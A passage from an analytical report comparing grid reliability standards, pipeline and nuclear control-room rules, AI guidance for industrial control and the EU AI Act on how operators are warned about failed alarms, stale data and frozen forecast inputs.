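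The analysis procedure covers tools such as the state estimator and contingency analysis. NERC's examples of criteria include how closely the solution fits the measurements and how many of the possible failures the software analyzed. If a company's list has 1,000 possible failures and the software analyzes only 900, the operator needs to know that a screen with no warnings does not cover the other 100.

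The company must show the quality of its data "to the System Operator". The requirement on analysis doesn't name a recipient, and NERC interprets the recipient as operating personnel, including support staff. A company could therefore comply by showing only an engineer that the state estimator has not solved. This could allow a communication gap like the one between support staff and operators at FirstEnergy in 2003.

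### The alarm monitor

The third requirement is that an "alarm process monitor" must notify the operators if the alarm processor fails. NERC allows the monitor to be an application inside the same monitoring system, provided that a stall in the alarm processor doesn't stop the monitor too. FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled program from the main one, so a monitor that ran as part of that program would not have helped.

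Such a monitor can check for a heartbeat signal, a short message that the alarm program sends every few seconds, and alert the operator if the messages stop. The standards let the company choose the method. A heartbeat can miss a failure, because one part of the program may keep sending it while the part that handles alarms is stuck. Passing a test alarm through the whole chain is a stricter check.

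In 2008, a NERC task force recommended that a standard specify a minimum availability for alarm tools. The final requirement is only that companies tell their operators about each failure, so a company whose alarms failed every week could still comply.

### From the blackout to the rule

NERC set up the task force in 2004 and opened a project to write the standards in 2009. It paused the project in early 2011 to work on other standards. That September, the loss of a single line led to outages for 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, and investigators again found that operators knew too little about the state of the grid. Work resumed in 2015. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, approved these in September 2016. NERC's plan included an 18-month lead time, so the start date was April 1, 2018, more than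 14 years after the blackout.

Accidents are therefore the main support for these standards, but NERC and FERC disagreed about how direct the link was. Each requirement has a risk level that helps determine the penalty for breaking it. NERC proposed a "medium" level for all of them, arguing that they came from a technical committee's recommendations and were not directly connected to the conclusions of the 2003 blackout report. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) rejected this for the data requirements and raised them to "high". The blackout report had listed poor real-time diagnostic support as one of four groups of causes and had called for guidance on the integrity of the data in wide-area displays. FERC also thought it inconsistent to rate monitoring the grid as high-risk but the accuracy of the monitoring data as less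 important.

FERC had the better argument about data. But the alarm monitor requirement stayed at "medium", although it has the clearest precedent of any requirement in the events of 2003.

The blackouts are good evidence that operators need to know when a tool has failed, but they don't show whether a color code or a flag is the better way to tell them. NERC's petition cites no test of whether operators notice either. In the experiments on missing data, people still rated data highly when a chart marked the estimates in color but kept the line unbroken, which is a reason for caution.

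The "(i)" in the standards' numbers marks the change in risk level. The last entry in the version history of IRO-018-1(i), NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, is from December 2019, when NERC moved the explanatory guidance to a separate document without changing the requirements. The version is still in use. NBEUB's *Reliability Standards*, a list kept by the energy regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, includes it alongside entries from July 2026.

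### Compliance and the 2021 review

Auditors look for a written procedure and for evidence that staff followed it, such as logs, checklists and voice recordings. Leaving out one of the three parts of a procedure is a moderate violation, leaving out two is high, and leaving out all three is severe. Reliability coordinators normally have to keep evidence about the quality of their analysis for only 30 days. These audits can establish that a company has an indicator and a procedure for using it, but it would take a different test to find out whether operators notice the indicator during a storm.

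For a joint review, staff from FERC, NERC and its regional bodies visited nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators to discuss how they assess the grid when data or tools fail. FERC (2021) reports that operators were prepared for limited failures because they had backup systems and duplicate data sources. For rarer events, such as a large loss of data or a failure of the main analysis tools lasting more than two hours, companies needed to develop other sources and methods.

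Two hours is a long time, given that the 2003 cascade began less than two hours after FirstEnergy's alarms stopped. Companies may also need a much earlier trigger for their backup plans. In *Real-time Assessments*, a presentation on the review, Calhoun and Thiry (2021) suggest setting a fixed criterion, such as 10 or 15 minutes, and training staff to use it.

Calhoun and Thiry, who worked for NERC and one of its regional bodies, also asked companies how they identify stale data, what alarms they have for it, how they tell a data problem from a model problem, and at what point they can no longer rely on the state estimator. The standards had been in force for three years, but each company was still working out its own answers. The presentation recommends metrics that show operators how much inaccurate data affects the result, which is more useful than a count of bad readings. The review's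 finding that operators were prepared comes from discussions at nine companies, so it is expert judgment and doesn't measure how operators perform when data fails.

### Pipelines and nuclear plants

The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, issued its control-room rule in December 2009. The rule requires pipeline companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points that staff have taken off scan, so the control system no longer collects their readings. The same review covers points that have inhibited alarms, have produced false alarms, or have had a forced or manual value in place for longer than the work required. At least once a year, companies must also check alarm settings and review the volume of activity directed at each operator.

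The rule is more specific than the grid standards about alarms that someone has switched off, and it includes a review of false alarms, which the grid standards lack. However, it is much slower than they are. A monthly review can find a gauge that somebody forgot to put back on scan, but an operator deciding whether a leak alarm is real needs to know about the gauge that night.

Evidence from accidents also supports this rule. In a 2005 study of control systems on liquid pipelines, the NTSB examined 13 accidents and found that some aspect of the system had contributed to ten of them. The rupture at Marshall illustrates the problem, because Enbridge's leak detector was using gauges that workers had cut off from the pipeline by closing valves. Those gauges were still on scan, so a review of off-scan points would have missed them. The rupture came seven months after PHMSA issued the rule but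 before companies had to follow it, so it doesn't show whether the rule works.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use the NUREG-0700 guidelines to review control-room displays at nuclear plants. When an instrument or the display system fails, the guidelines call for a distinct change on the screen to show that the displayed plant conditions are invalid. For the most important safety readings, the display should also show whether the data has passed a validity check, failed one or not been checked. Marking unchecked data is valuable because an unchecked reading looks the same as a good one on most screens, and the operator may assume that someone has checked it.

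The first edition came out in 1981, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there had thought a relief valve was closed because of a light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The accident justifies the general principle, and the detailed guidelines draw on human-factors research, older design standards and expert judgment. They are advice to reviewers, and a plant can meet the underlying safety requirements in other ways.

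### The nine-agency principles on AI

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems in December 2025. It warns that alarm errors add to operators' mental load, and advises companies to learn how often a system gives false positives and how that compares with the base rate of true positives. It also advises them to set thresholds for falling back to a system without AI and to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors.

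The arithmetic of rare events supports the advice on base rates. In the agencies' own example, a company wants an AI system to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and requires that erroneous alarms be "rare". If the generator has a 1% chance of failing in any month, a system with the ridge detector's 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate would give a false alarm about once in 20 months, which most people would call rare. But it would give a true alarm only about once in nine years, so 85% of its alarms would be false. A company that writes such a requirement should specify whether it means few false alarms per year or a small share of all alarms.

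The agencies rely on expert judgment for their claim about how alarm errors affect operators, and cite no experiment or accident. Laboratory studies support part of the claim by showing that false alarms reduce compliance and slow responses. The agencies acknowledge that the advice to explain a model's reasoning has weaker support, and they call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control.

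### The Monash guidelines

Goodwin and colleagues at Monash University followed their eye-tracking study with 25 guidelines for control-room displays. Under one of them, a display should show "confidence levels, prediction intervals, or uncertainty ranges" instead of a single output, to convey how certain the AI is. This treats a model's confidence and the spread of a forecast as interchangeable, so a designer could follow the guideline by showing either one, although both would have looked normal on the evening the ridge gauge froze.

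The guideline is based on published literature and was not tested on operators. Goodwin and colleagues say that explanations of AI output still need testing. The road-salting experiments support showing the chance of an event, at least for students, but the evidence for showing confidence scores is much more mixed.

The guidelines also advise against relying on red and green, because about 8% of men in Australia have a color vision deficiency. A company that does use a traffic-light scheme should repeat the information in another form, such as shape or position. A code that marks bad data by turning a reading from green to red would therefore need another cue, such as a symbol.

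The second is to use muted grays for background information, such as map layers, so that important data stands out. A designer who also chose gray for stale readings could make a failed weather station look like part of the map. None of the 25 guidelines deals with missing or stale data. One recommends showing a summary first and the details on request, which keeps the screen clear but could hide a station failure until the operator opens the details of the alert it affects.

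### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further by making some duties legally binding. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that recommends shutting off a line to prevent a fire might well qualify, but a forecast that a company uses only to buy tomorrow's power probably would not.

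The provider of a high-risk system must state in its instructions how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override or stop it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply to critical infrastructure from December 2, 2027.

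An accuracy figure in a manual describes average performance, so it has the same limitation as a calibration check over 1,000 evenings. The duty to list circumstances that reduce accuracy could be more useful. For example, a provider could state that typical errors rise from 4 mph to 6 mph when the ridge station is down. But the operator would still need to see on the screen that the station was down.

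The oversight duties mostly reflect the judgment of legislators and their advisers. Experiments confirm that people can rely too much on a model, but there is less evidence that making them aware of this helps. In the photograph experiments, for example, teaching people that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve their final answers.

### Whether any of them covers a forecast's inputs

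The table shows how each document would apply if the gauge on the ridge were stuck at a calm reading and tomorrow's wind forecast still used it. The pipeline and nuclear documents don't cover power lines, but the table treats them as if they did.

| Document | Force | Must someone warn the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid standards | Mandatory | Only if the company also needs the gauge for real-time monitoring or analysis |
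| Pipeline rule | Mandatory | No, though a monthly review would list a gauge that staff had taken off scan |
| NUREG-0700 | Review guidelines | Yes where the reading itself appears, if the system detects the fault; less clearly for the forecast |
| Nine-agency principles | Voluntary | No, though a log of the model's inputs would record the frozen value |
| Monash guidelines | Advice | No |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Not explicitly |

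The grid standards come close. They cover data for "Real-time Assessments", which evaluate the grid's present condition and what would happen if a line or generator failed, but don't forecast tomorrow's wind. A utility that uses the gauge to calculate how much current a line can carry now would probably have to flag a bad reading, because line ratings are among the inputs to an assessment. If the utility uses the gauge only for the fire forecast, the standards leave it to decide how to handle bad readings. The wording for balancing authorities is a little broader, since it covers real-time data for their "analysis functions", which could arguably include a forecast for the next hour.

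The nine agencies recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. An investigator could learn from such a log, weeks after a fire, that the forecast had relied on a frozen gauge. The log could also be used to alert the operator at the time, but the agencies recommend it for audits and analysis. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that controls a high-risk system's input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Using a frozen reading would be hard to defend under that duty, but the Act doesn't require the screen to show which inputs are missing.

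A utility could extend the grid standards to forecasts without waiting for a regulator, because their three-part procedure fits forecasts well. The criteria might include any important station whose reading has not changed for an hour. The indicator would appear beside the exceedance probability, and the action might be to switch to a version of the forecast built without that station. A regulator who wanted to make this compulsory would have a harder task than FERC did in 2016, because none of the accidents investigated above began with a forecast that had lost an input. The regulator would have to rely on calculations and simulations, such as those showing that the chance of damaging wind can be twice as high when a station is lost, even though the number on the screen stays the same.
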